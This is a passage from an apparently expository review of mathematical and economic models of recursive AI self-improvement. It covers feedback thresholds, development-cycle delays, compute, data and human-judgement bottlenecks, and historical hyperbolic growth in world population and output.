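The length of the cycle, τ, does not affect whether R_AI is above 1, but it limits how fast small gains can amplify. Suppose that a discovery puts a developer slightly ahead of its expected path. However much research effort the developer adds, that lead cannot grow faster than

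ln(R_AI)/τ

If R_AI is 1.5 and τ is six months, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5, or 0.81 per year. A lead of 1% could grow to at most 1.5% after six months and 2.25% after a year. With a three-month cycle, it could reach about 5% after a year.

The actual rate, m, is lower, because research takes time as well. It solves

m + u = u R_AI e^(−mτ)

where u is the rate at which current progress makes further research harder. With a six-month cycle and u = 1 per year, m is 0.29. Doing research ten times as fast raises u to 10, but m only to 0.68. Halving the cycle as well raises m to 1.18. Once research is fast, shortening the cycle does more than adding effort.

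Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find the same pattern for the whole path of A. In their model, any fixed deployment delay D, however short, prevents a blow-up. If r is above 1, growth is eventually doubly exponential, without requiring a special function such as A log A. Log(log A) then grows at the rate ln(r)/D, so log A is multiplied by r during each delay. With r = 1.386, a published estimate that they use for illustration, a path that has completed 10 doublings will have completed about 14 after one delay and 19 after two.

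The feedback in Burtsev's model can also end by itself. He assumes that each research paradigm has a frontier and that research becomes harder without limit as capability approaches it. R_AI then falls below 1 before capability reaches the frontier, unless a breakthrough moves the frontier outward. In his scenarios, he sets the delay to six months and places human-level general AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way. Going from human-level general AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak for R_AI ever to reach 1, and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback he tries.

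That last interval is shorter than the delay itself. A six-month cycle therefore does not guarantee six months between major thresholds, because gains from the previous cycle can still be arriving. Burtsev had no direct estimates of the feedback strengths and chose them to cover a range of behaviour, so the durations are not forecasts.

### Ceilings, floors and phases

Diminishing returns with a constant exponent slow A down but never stop it. Ord attributes this to the simplicity of the power law, since other equations level off easily. The standard example is the logistic equation,

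dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term is negligible at first, so A grows exponentially. Absolute growth is fastest at A = K/2, and A then levels off at K, producing an S-curve. A similar term can make hyperbolic growth level off too.

Self-improvement could plateau before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself, although discussions of it sometimes assume otherwise. Ord lists several possible reasons. An optimal neural network might still be far from the best possible algorithm, silicon chips might be far from the best possible hardware, and training data might lack information that some skills require. Progress could also stall because of flaws in the system that began the process, so two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

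Some limits apply to how fast capability improves rather than the level it can reach. Jafari and colleagues derive caps on the rate of improvement from electrical power, cooling, memory bandwidth and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A minimum time for each development cycle also limits the rate, but its effect depends on how much capability each cycle adds.

| Limit | Growth once the limit takes hold |
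|---|---|
| Ceiling on A | levels off, completing an S-curve |
| Cap on dA/dt | straight line |
| Cap on the percentage growth rate | exponential |
| Floor on generation time, each cycle adds the same amount | straight line |
| Floor on generation time, each cycle adds the same percentage | exponential |
| Floor on generation time, each cycle adds a rising percentage | super-exponential if the percentage rises without limit, but never singular |

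Suppose a developer improves A by 50% in every cycle. The first cycle takes a year, and each later cycle takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, A would become infinite after exactly ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, growth still accelerates in the same way for about the first nine years, from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. After that, the growth rate stays constant. At the ten-year mark, A is about 650,000 times its starting level.

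Ord finds such a path quite plausible and divides it into phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle, which raises the growth rate and makes progress super-exponential. Once the cycle cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The growth rate would probably start rising more slowly before the second phase ended, so a hyperbola might fit only the earlier part of that phase.

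This sequence depends on each cycle adding about the same percentage. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, the percentage would fall, and growth could slow even while the cycle was at its shortest.

### What measurements can establish

Whether the blow-up integral converges depends on f(A) at every level of A, however high, but researchers can measure f(A) only at levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. For example, if A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but always finite.

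Measuring the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A does not remove the problem. If dA/dt = A log A, A never becomes infinite in finite time, yet the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 whenever A is above 1. When A is 22,000 the elasticity is 1.1, the same as for dA/dt = A^1.1, where A does become infinite in finite time. After ten more doublings, the elasticity for A log A is still 1.06. An elasticity below 1 can also mislead. If dA/dt = e^A, the elasticity equals A, so growth looks slower than exponential while A is below 1, even though A becomes infinite in finite time.

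This limits the tests that Jafari and colleagues propose, in which AI developers estimate the elasticity from their own records of capability and resources. An elasticity below 1 is reassuring about the range those records cover, but applying it to more capable systems means assuming that the relationship will not change.

Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer sees every one and knows both the starting rate and the size of the acceleration to test for. With p = 1.39 and improvements of 10% each, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to achieve 5% error rates, by which time A has risen sixteenfold.

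The date of the blow-up is also hard to predict in that model, even with no delay and every parameter known. The standard deviation of the remaining time is about 14% of its expected value if each improvement raises A by 10%, and 37% if each one doubles A. These percentages stay the same however close the blow-up is.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

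The power-law model is still largely useful over a finite range. Its threshold holds in the delay models, where r must still be above 1 for feedback to outweigh diminishing returns, and the delay only affects how quickly this shows. Its predictions of size and timing are less robust. In the earlier worked example with p = 1.5, A reached 4, 16 and 400 at t = 1, 1.5 and 1.9. If improvements arrive only at the end of cycles lasting 0.1, about a sixth of the first doubling time, A is instead 3.4, 9.2 and 34 at those times.

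The stepwise path reaches 400 at about t = 2.3, four cycles late, or about a year if each cycle takes three months. The continuous equation is therefore a reasonable guide to the first few doublings, but its blow-up date should not serve as a forecast unless the cycles are very short compared with the time remaining.

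## Theory: compute, data and human bottlenecks

In the models so far, research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But a thousand times as many researchers would achieve less than a thousand times as much if they had to share the same chips for their experiments, or wait for the same few people to choose between their ideas. How much less depends on how well the plentiful inputs can substitute for the scarce one, which economists usually represent with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function.

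### How easily one input replaces another

With two inputs, research labour L (human or AI) and experimental compute E, the function is

R = [aL^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a cost-minimising developer will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. When σ is very large, the inputs add up. When σ is 0, research requires them in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^a E^(1−a).

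Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1 and experimental compute stays fixed. If σ = 1, a thousandfold rise in labour raises effort by √1,000, or about 32 times. If σ = 0.5, the function becomes

R = 2/(1/L + 1/E)

and the same thousandfold rise does not quite double effort. No amount of labour can take it past 2. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, which with equal weights is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level.

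| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

If σ is slightly below 1, the constraint therefore stays weak for a long time, but if σ is 0.5, it binds almost immediately.

Everyday experience of research does little to distinguish these cases. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI labour could greatly speed up progress because progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today. That may well be true, but the speed-up from adding labour could still have a low limit. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour by nine tenths reduces effort by 82%, while increasing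 labour tenfold raises effort by only 82%.

### What a ceiling on effort does to growth

If AI does all the research labour on fixed compute, L rises in proportion to A. As with partial automation, acceleration sustains itself while rs is above 1. In the equal-weights example s, the response of effort to A, starts at 0.5. With σ below 1 it falls towards 0 as labour becomes plentiful, and acceleration ends when

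L/E = (r−1)^(σ/(1−σ))

With r = 3 and σ = 0.5, acceleration ends once labour has doubled. Raising r to 5 extends it by only one more doubling of labour. But with r = 3 and σ = 0.9, acceleration continues until labour has grown 512-fold.

Once effort is close to its ceiling, the AI workforce might as well be a human staff of constant size, and Jones's equation gives the same long-run result as it did for one:

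A grows in proportion to t^(1/β)

This is a straight line if β = 1. If β = 1/3, which corresponds to r = 3 when λ = 1, it grows as the cube of time. Each doubling would then take 0.63 times as long as the one before without the bottleneck, and takes 1.26 times as long at the ceiling. The bottleneck therefore turns a hyperbolic curve into one whose doublings take longer and longer. But a loop strong enough to worry about has a low β, so the curve is usually still well above a straight line.

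The ceiling also moves if the scarce input grows. Suppose developers keep buying chips, so that E rises exponentially at the rate g_E while labour stays abundant. Effort then rises at the same rate as E, and

g_A = r g_E

If r = 1 and experimental compute doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year. When compute is the bottleneck, progress is therefore steadily exponential for as long as developers keep buying compute at that pace. AI revenue could prolong this growth by paying for more compute.

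### Which inputs could run short

Experimental compute is the leading candidate for a bottleneck, because most ideas in AI research have to be tested before anyone knows whether they work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the production function, only one of which accounts for the growing size of leading models, to data from four AI companies. The two versions gave opposite answers about whether labour and compute are substitutes. If useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, a given stock of chips can run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

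Training compute is used to build the AI systems that do the research, and their capability depends on effective compute. A fixed stock of training chips therefore slows the growth of effective compute but does not cap it, because algorithmic efficiency can keep rising. This would not hold if many algorithmic gains appeared only in larger training runs, because a developer that stopped scaling up would stop finding them.

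Data could limit capability even when compute is plentiful. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. They also report that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more able than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around these limits by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. This method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

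Data is a bottleneck in the model's sense if it comes from outside, as a fixed input like E. If AI researchers can produce it, more research labour yields more data, so data belongs inside the loop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends the second view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the main training run on text) than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and methods of generating synthetic text, which is work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other subjects. This is good evidence about pre-training, but weaker evidence about skills for which no text exists to filter.

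### Tasks that resist automation

Human judgement is another scarce input. People could remain necessary for a few research tasks long after AI systems have taken over the rest, and those slower tasks would then hold back research as a whole. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is central to Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2017 analysis of AI and economic growth. In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve limit progress, however productive machines become at everything else.

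Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, quantifies the effect of bottlenecks. His model divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and calculates how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. The parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks through the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 1/(1−θ). His main example uses θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. Spending on machines of all kinds starts at a third of the budget.

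If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already perform, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. The laboratory could move the machines' third of the budget to its human staff, increasing human work by half. Machine tasks would also no longer delay research, which would speed up progress by another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest require microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

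Automating more of the tasks people do speeds up progress far more than making the AI more productive. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. By the same formula, the limit at 99% would be 22,500 times, since with σ = 0.5 every tenfold cut in the human share raises the limit a hundredfold. Benjamin Jones therefore expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest ones in drug development. AI research falls somewhere in between, because it is software work that needs a great deal of experimentation.

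These multiples describe an immediate jump in the rate of progress. They raise k in the simple equation. Because later discoveries are harder to make, the long-run gain in the growth rate is smaller than the initial one.

Tadepalli derives the corresponding ceiling inside the feedback loop. If people are still necessary for a share h of research tasks, and the supply of AI labour is unlimited, research effort cannot exceed

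R_max = L_H × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L_H is the number of human researchers. With σ = 0.5 and h = 10%, the ceiling is 100 times what the same people could do alone. With σ close to 0 it is only 10 times. The lower figure is Amdahl's law from computer engineering, by which a job that is one-tenth impossible to speed up can never run more than ten times as fast.

Whether human tasks slow progress to linear growth thus depends on whether automation stops. If h stops falling at a positive value and staff numbers are constant, effort has a fixed ceiling and A grows as t^(1/β). If h keeps falling by a constant percentage each year, the ceiling rises exponentially, at 1/(1−σ) times that rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones had found the same for whole economies, where automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Growth can also accelerate,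 as in Tadepalli's model, if progress in AI itself makes h fall faster.

### One component improves and another does not

AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of a training process than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two steps whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency is

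1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve only the second step. If the two steps start out equally demanding, with A₁ = A₂ = 2, then A starts at 1. Doubling A₂ four times raises A to 1.33, 1.6, 1.78 and then 1.88. Even if A₂ went to infinity at a finite date, A would only reach 2.

The size of the spurt depends on how much of the computing is used by the part that AI can improve. If the second step had used 99% of the computing at the start, A could have risen a hundredfold before the first step limited it. After the spurt, overall efficiency grows about as fast as A₁. If people are still improving the first step by 50% a year, growth in A will settle at about 50% a year too.

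A component can also run into its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two. The early gains from AI may be especially prone to both problems, because Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Rapid progress on tasks that take few resources to check would be weak evidence about progress on the others.

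### The case for near-linear progress

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these bottlenecks in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He accepts that AI systems are becoming central to AI development and will automate engineering and much routine model research. But he expects friction to grow as developers use more AI systems, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

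His first friction is that agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's prediction error on test data. The best researchers make many ideas work together and trade off many measures at once, and a model with better scores is often no more useful. This is another form of the two-component argument, and it implies that progress speeds up for a while and then returns to the pace of the human-led part. Progress would then be linear only if the human-led part was already progressing linearly.

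The second friction is the difficulty of using many agents at once. One researcher can benefit from running three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly doubtful about large groups of agents. These limits imply a low λ in Jones's equation. With λ = 0.2, β = 1 and AI doing all the research, A grows as t^1.25 on fixed compute, which is close to linear. If compute grows exponentially, A also grows exponentially, at a quarter of compute's growth rate.

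The remaining source of friction Lambert describes is competition for resources. He expects people to keep deciding which projects get expensive computing time, and he doubts that companies will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised. He considers this a small drag on progress. If AI researchers always get a constant fraction of the available compute as a result, growth slows but keeps the same shape.

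In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress is not yet visibly accelerating.

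Naam bases his estimate on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1. His figure therefore puts the strength, rs, at between 0.1 and 0.2. If outside inputs alone would make research effort grow at a rate g, then

g_A = r(g + s g_A), so g_A = rg/(1−rs)

and feedback of that strength makes efficiency grow 11% to 25% faster than it would have without any. The growth is still exponential. Only if the outside inputs stopped growing would A slow to t^(1/(β(1−rs))), which for β = 1 lies between t^1.11 and t^1.25. Naam himself expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. His critique is an argument against a singularity, and it supports near-linear growth only in combination with a halt in spending.

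François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, used a different argument to reach a linear forecast in a 2017 essay. He argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he judged that it advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating larger fields. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) addresses only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and does not attempt to make the whole case for an explosion.

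Chollet's observation is hard to fit into Jones's equation, where exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress for any constant r. Linear progress would require r to fall continually towards 0. Alternatively, Chollet may be judging "steady" progress on a roughly logarithmic scale. Lambert's forecast has the same ambiguity. If a model's usefulness rises by one step every time effective compute grows tenfold, usefulness can grow linearly while effective compute grows exponentially.

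A simpler argument leads to nearly linear growth. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) assumes that designing better machines is like playing better chess, in that each further improvement takes more computing. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then in the long run it grows as T log T, where T is time. Squaring the machine's intelligence, from a thousand units to a million, would only double its rate of improvement. The result depends entirely on the assumed logarithmic relationship, which CITP finds plausible but does not claim to know is correct. The argument also leaves out growth in outside inputs.

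### Ways around the bottlenecks

The main reply on experimental compute is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the cost of experiments as well as of training runs, so the same chips could run more and more of them. Let x be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when A rises by 1%. If σ is below 1 and labour is abundant, research effort rises by x% too, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

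rx > 1

With x = 1, the bottleneck disappears and the threshold is again r = 1. With x = 0, the ceiling is unchanged.

The value of x depends on how the compute needed for an experiment changes as efficiency improves. If an experiment has to train a model of some fixed ability, each doubling of efficiency halves the compute it needs, and x is 1. If it has to use 1% of the compute used in the largest training run, the compute it needs never falls on a fixed stock of chips, and x is 0. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

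Smaller experiments could help in that case. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these extrapolations. If experiments needed only 0.01% of the largest run's compute instead of 1%, the same chips could support a hundred times as many, raising the ceiling on effort by the same factor. That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once. For acceleration to continue, the necessary fraction would have to keep shrinking as AI improved, and experiments on increasingly small models may be less useful for predicting what works in much larger ones.

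Some argue that human judgement will not remain a bottleneck because AI will automate the tasks that still require it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues this by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel notes that AI did this without being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies care whether a new method trains better models and hardly care whether a theory explains it. Many useful methods also combine existing ideas. Patel cites an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

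Critics answer that AI research is harder to check than mathematics, because someone has to decide what to measure. Patel suggests tests of general ability, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Progress on such tests would be harder to fake than progress on a single benchmark. But choosing among them and noticing when a better score no longer means a better model require the kind of judgement that Lambert expects to stay with people.

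Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how tightly they would constrain the rest. These unknowns matter most when automation is nearly complete. With σ = 0.5, going from 98% to 99% automation raises the ceiling on research effort fourfold, as much as going from 0% to 50%.

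## The historical record of population and economic growth

The best-known real case of long hyperbolic growth is the human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. This corresponds to p of about 2 in the simple growth equation, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Under this formula, the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

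Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against the hazards of nature. They therefore made the growth rate rise with population size. Their curve differed from the population estimates by about 7% on average, and the date at which it reaches infinity did not depend only on recent data. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted that date to within 30 years from the estimates available in his time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

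The exact day given for doomsday was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected something to slow growth.

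### How the prediction failed

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and a growth rate of 0.83% for the year. The equation gives about 480 billion for the same day. Even with the blow-up moved to mid-2032, the late end of the margin of error, it implies about 31 billion people in 2026.

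The growth rate of the world's population peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.*, finds that the formula held up until the 1990s, three decades after the population growth rate had peaked. In 1963 the population was growing faster than the roughly 1.6% a year that the formula required, and the resulting lead took decades to disappear. As late as 1987, *Science* published a follow-up entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby lists among the replies to the original paper. The growth rate fell behind the formula sooner. To stay on the curve, it had to pass 2% in 1977 and 3% in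 1994, but by then it was falling.

### The loop between people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the acceleration of population growth and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. More people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so a larger population improves its technology faster. For most of history, better technology then supported more people instead of making each person richer.

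Let A stand for technology in general. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of A is cN, where c is a constant. Suppose also that the population rises by s% whenever technology improves by 1%. Then the growth rate of N is scN, and

dN/dt = scN²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, close to von Foerster's result. Kremer estimated an exponent of about 2.2 from data up to 1960.

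When people live at subsistence level on a fixed amount of land, s can be large. Suppose output is proportional to A × N^(2/3). A 1% improvement in technology then raises income per person, and the population grows by about 3% before income per person returns to its original level, so s is about 3. Kremer's simplest model does not include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With Jones's β added to represent it, the loop produces hyperbolic growth when rs > 1, the same condition as for partly automated AI research. If s = 3, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed one third.

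The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives UN figures of 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 now. If extra income no longer leads to extra people, s falls to zero or below, and no positive value of r can sustain the acceleration.

Ideas kept improving, and output per person kept growing. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth theory and the fall in birth rates together explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that growth becomes super-exponential only if higher output also produces more people. This account fits the facts well, though economists developed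 it after the acceleration had ended.

### A statistical model of world output

Total economic output may be a better guide than population to humanity's capacity for innovation, since a richer society can pay for more research even if its population is stable. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He fitted a model of the form

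growth rate of Y = kY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output and δ is a constant that mainly allows for depreciation. B equals p − 1, so growth is hyperbolic apart from the shocks and depreciation if B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes p about 1.55.

The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and each one alters the growth that follows. Roodman hoped that including them would make a blow-up possible but not inevitable. But starting from output in 2019, the model makes one practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. With other choices of data, the median fell between 2041 and 2060. The same model fitted to population gives 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen.

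In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of the work, Roodman reports that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This is a fairly easy test to pass because the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty, one blows up by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

A harder test is to predict each figure by fitting the model only to the data before it. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier history. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted. Even with data up to 2019, the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was about 7%, roughly twice the average rate since 2000.

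The predicted blow-up date has also moved later. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman got a median of 2031, which was 31 years ahead. With data up to 2019, the median was 2047, or 28 years ahead. The predicted singularity was therefore only three years closer after 19 more years.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He does not expect infinite output, but he thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion in growth. He also points out that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. When every input to the economy, including technology, depends on output, standard models almost never settle at a constant growth rate. They produce steady growth only when economists assume that an important input grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

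The feedback could also cause decline. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes to his model, one simulated economy took off and then collapsed as its resources ran out. Past acceleration therefore does not guarantee that the next large change will be upward.

### A sequence of exponential phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models the agricultural and industrial revolutions as changes from one exponential to another, rather than as small deviations from a single hyperbola. He fits three phases to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting phase and every 909 years in the farming phase, which became dominant around 4900 BCE. In the industrial phase it eventually doubles every 6.3 years, but the transition in the model is so gradual that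 industry becomes dominant only in 2020.

The phase model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. Some of this advantage comes from flexibility, since the phase model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only three. The doubling time it predicts for the industrial phase is also untested. World output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so it has not yet grown as fast as this version of the model implies.

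Hyperbolic growth speeds up continuously, so a long period of steady growth is evidence against it. Hanson's model allows steady growth until a new phase begins, and the next phase could be about a hundred times faster. If the change resembled the earlier ones, output would double roughly every two weeks. Hanson later estimated a doubling time of days, and described the evidence for such a change within the next century as weak.

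Two completed transitions give little basis for predicting the size or timing of a third. The phases don't rule out a singularity either. Roodman observes that an endless series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, would also reach infinity in finite time.

### Why the ancient data cannot settle it

The two models differ on whether growth rose gradually within the farming era or stayed roughly constant, and the data needed to choose between them are poor. Roodman cites error ranges for historical population of 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in 1 CE and 25% in 1700, compared with 1% today. The available estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but they agree partly because scholars have often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

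Errors in population estimates cause even larger errors in estimated growth. Suppose a population doubled over a thousand years. If historians put the starting figure 50% too high and the final figure 50% too low, the population would appear to have shrunk by a third. Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the early data, so we cannot conclude from this close fit that the model matches the true path.

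World output is even harder to estimate. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe by leaving fewer workers, but this method makes average world income fall between 1300 and 1400. The estimates therefore contain assumptions about the relationship between population and income, which a growth model is supposed to test.

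Such errors do less to weaken the broad finding of acceleration. When Roodman shrank or enlarged the early figures by a factor of up to 2.7, the median blow-up date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But this tests only for errors in one direction, not for the irregular errors that could hide a sequence of phases.

### Constant additions to productivity

Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it grows linearly, by about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. In data on 23 countries over 129 years, the linear model predicted productivity better than the exponential model in every country. The exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger.

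If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, a linear path adds about 0.025 each year. That increase was 2.5% growth in 1947 but only 0.9% by 2019, when productivity on this path was 2.8. The slowdown in percentage growth would then need no special explanation, because the same increase is added to a larger base each year.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) supports and extends the finding with a Bayesian method, which starts with a stated degree of belief in each model and updates it with the data. The additive model comes out ahead even when it starts with a low probability, and professional forecasts also fit it better. This is a useful second test, although Philippon co-wrote both papers.

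Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, offers an explanation for how linear innovation could coexist with exponential growth in GDP. In this theory, a constant number of new goods appears each year, and growth depends on how their prices and quantities change afterwards. Evidence that one quantity grows linearly therefore does not establish how another grows.

Productivity can grow additively over a century and still accelerate over millennia. For the distant past, Philippon finds several periods of linear growth, and the size of the annual increase differs between them. If it rises from each period to the next, productivity accelerates in steps, much as output does in Hanson's model.

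The finding is evidence against assuming that innovation naturally compounds, but it is weaker evidence about algorithmic efficiency. An economy's overall productivity can rise slowly despite huge gains in computing, because computing is only one of its many inputs.

### Could AI restore the broken link?

Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could revive the old feedback by turning money into researchers. Higher income no longer leads to more people, but it can buy chips, and a developer can copy an AI researcher onto as many chips as it can afford. Copying also avoids the two decades or more that a child takes to become a researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies.

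Restoring the link would not guarantee hyperbolic growth in the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating research alone might accelerate growth or leave it bounded, depending on how well many researchers can work in parallel and on other limits to research. Automating production, so that machines can build more machines, raises growth much more reliably in the models they review. They also note that constant exponential growth looks like a recent anomaly when viewed over long periods, so the fact that it has persisted since the Industrial Revolution does not prove that it will continue.

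The population record supports the claim that a feedback loop can keep growth accelerating for a very long time, and it also shows how such a loop can fail. In the 1960s, one link in the loop weakened and the growth rate began to fall, even though people had not run out of ideas or food and the fitted curve still looked accurate. An AI loop could weaken in the same way if efficiency gains stopped supplying more useful researchers, perhaps because there was too little compute for experiments.

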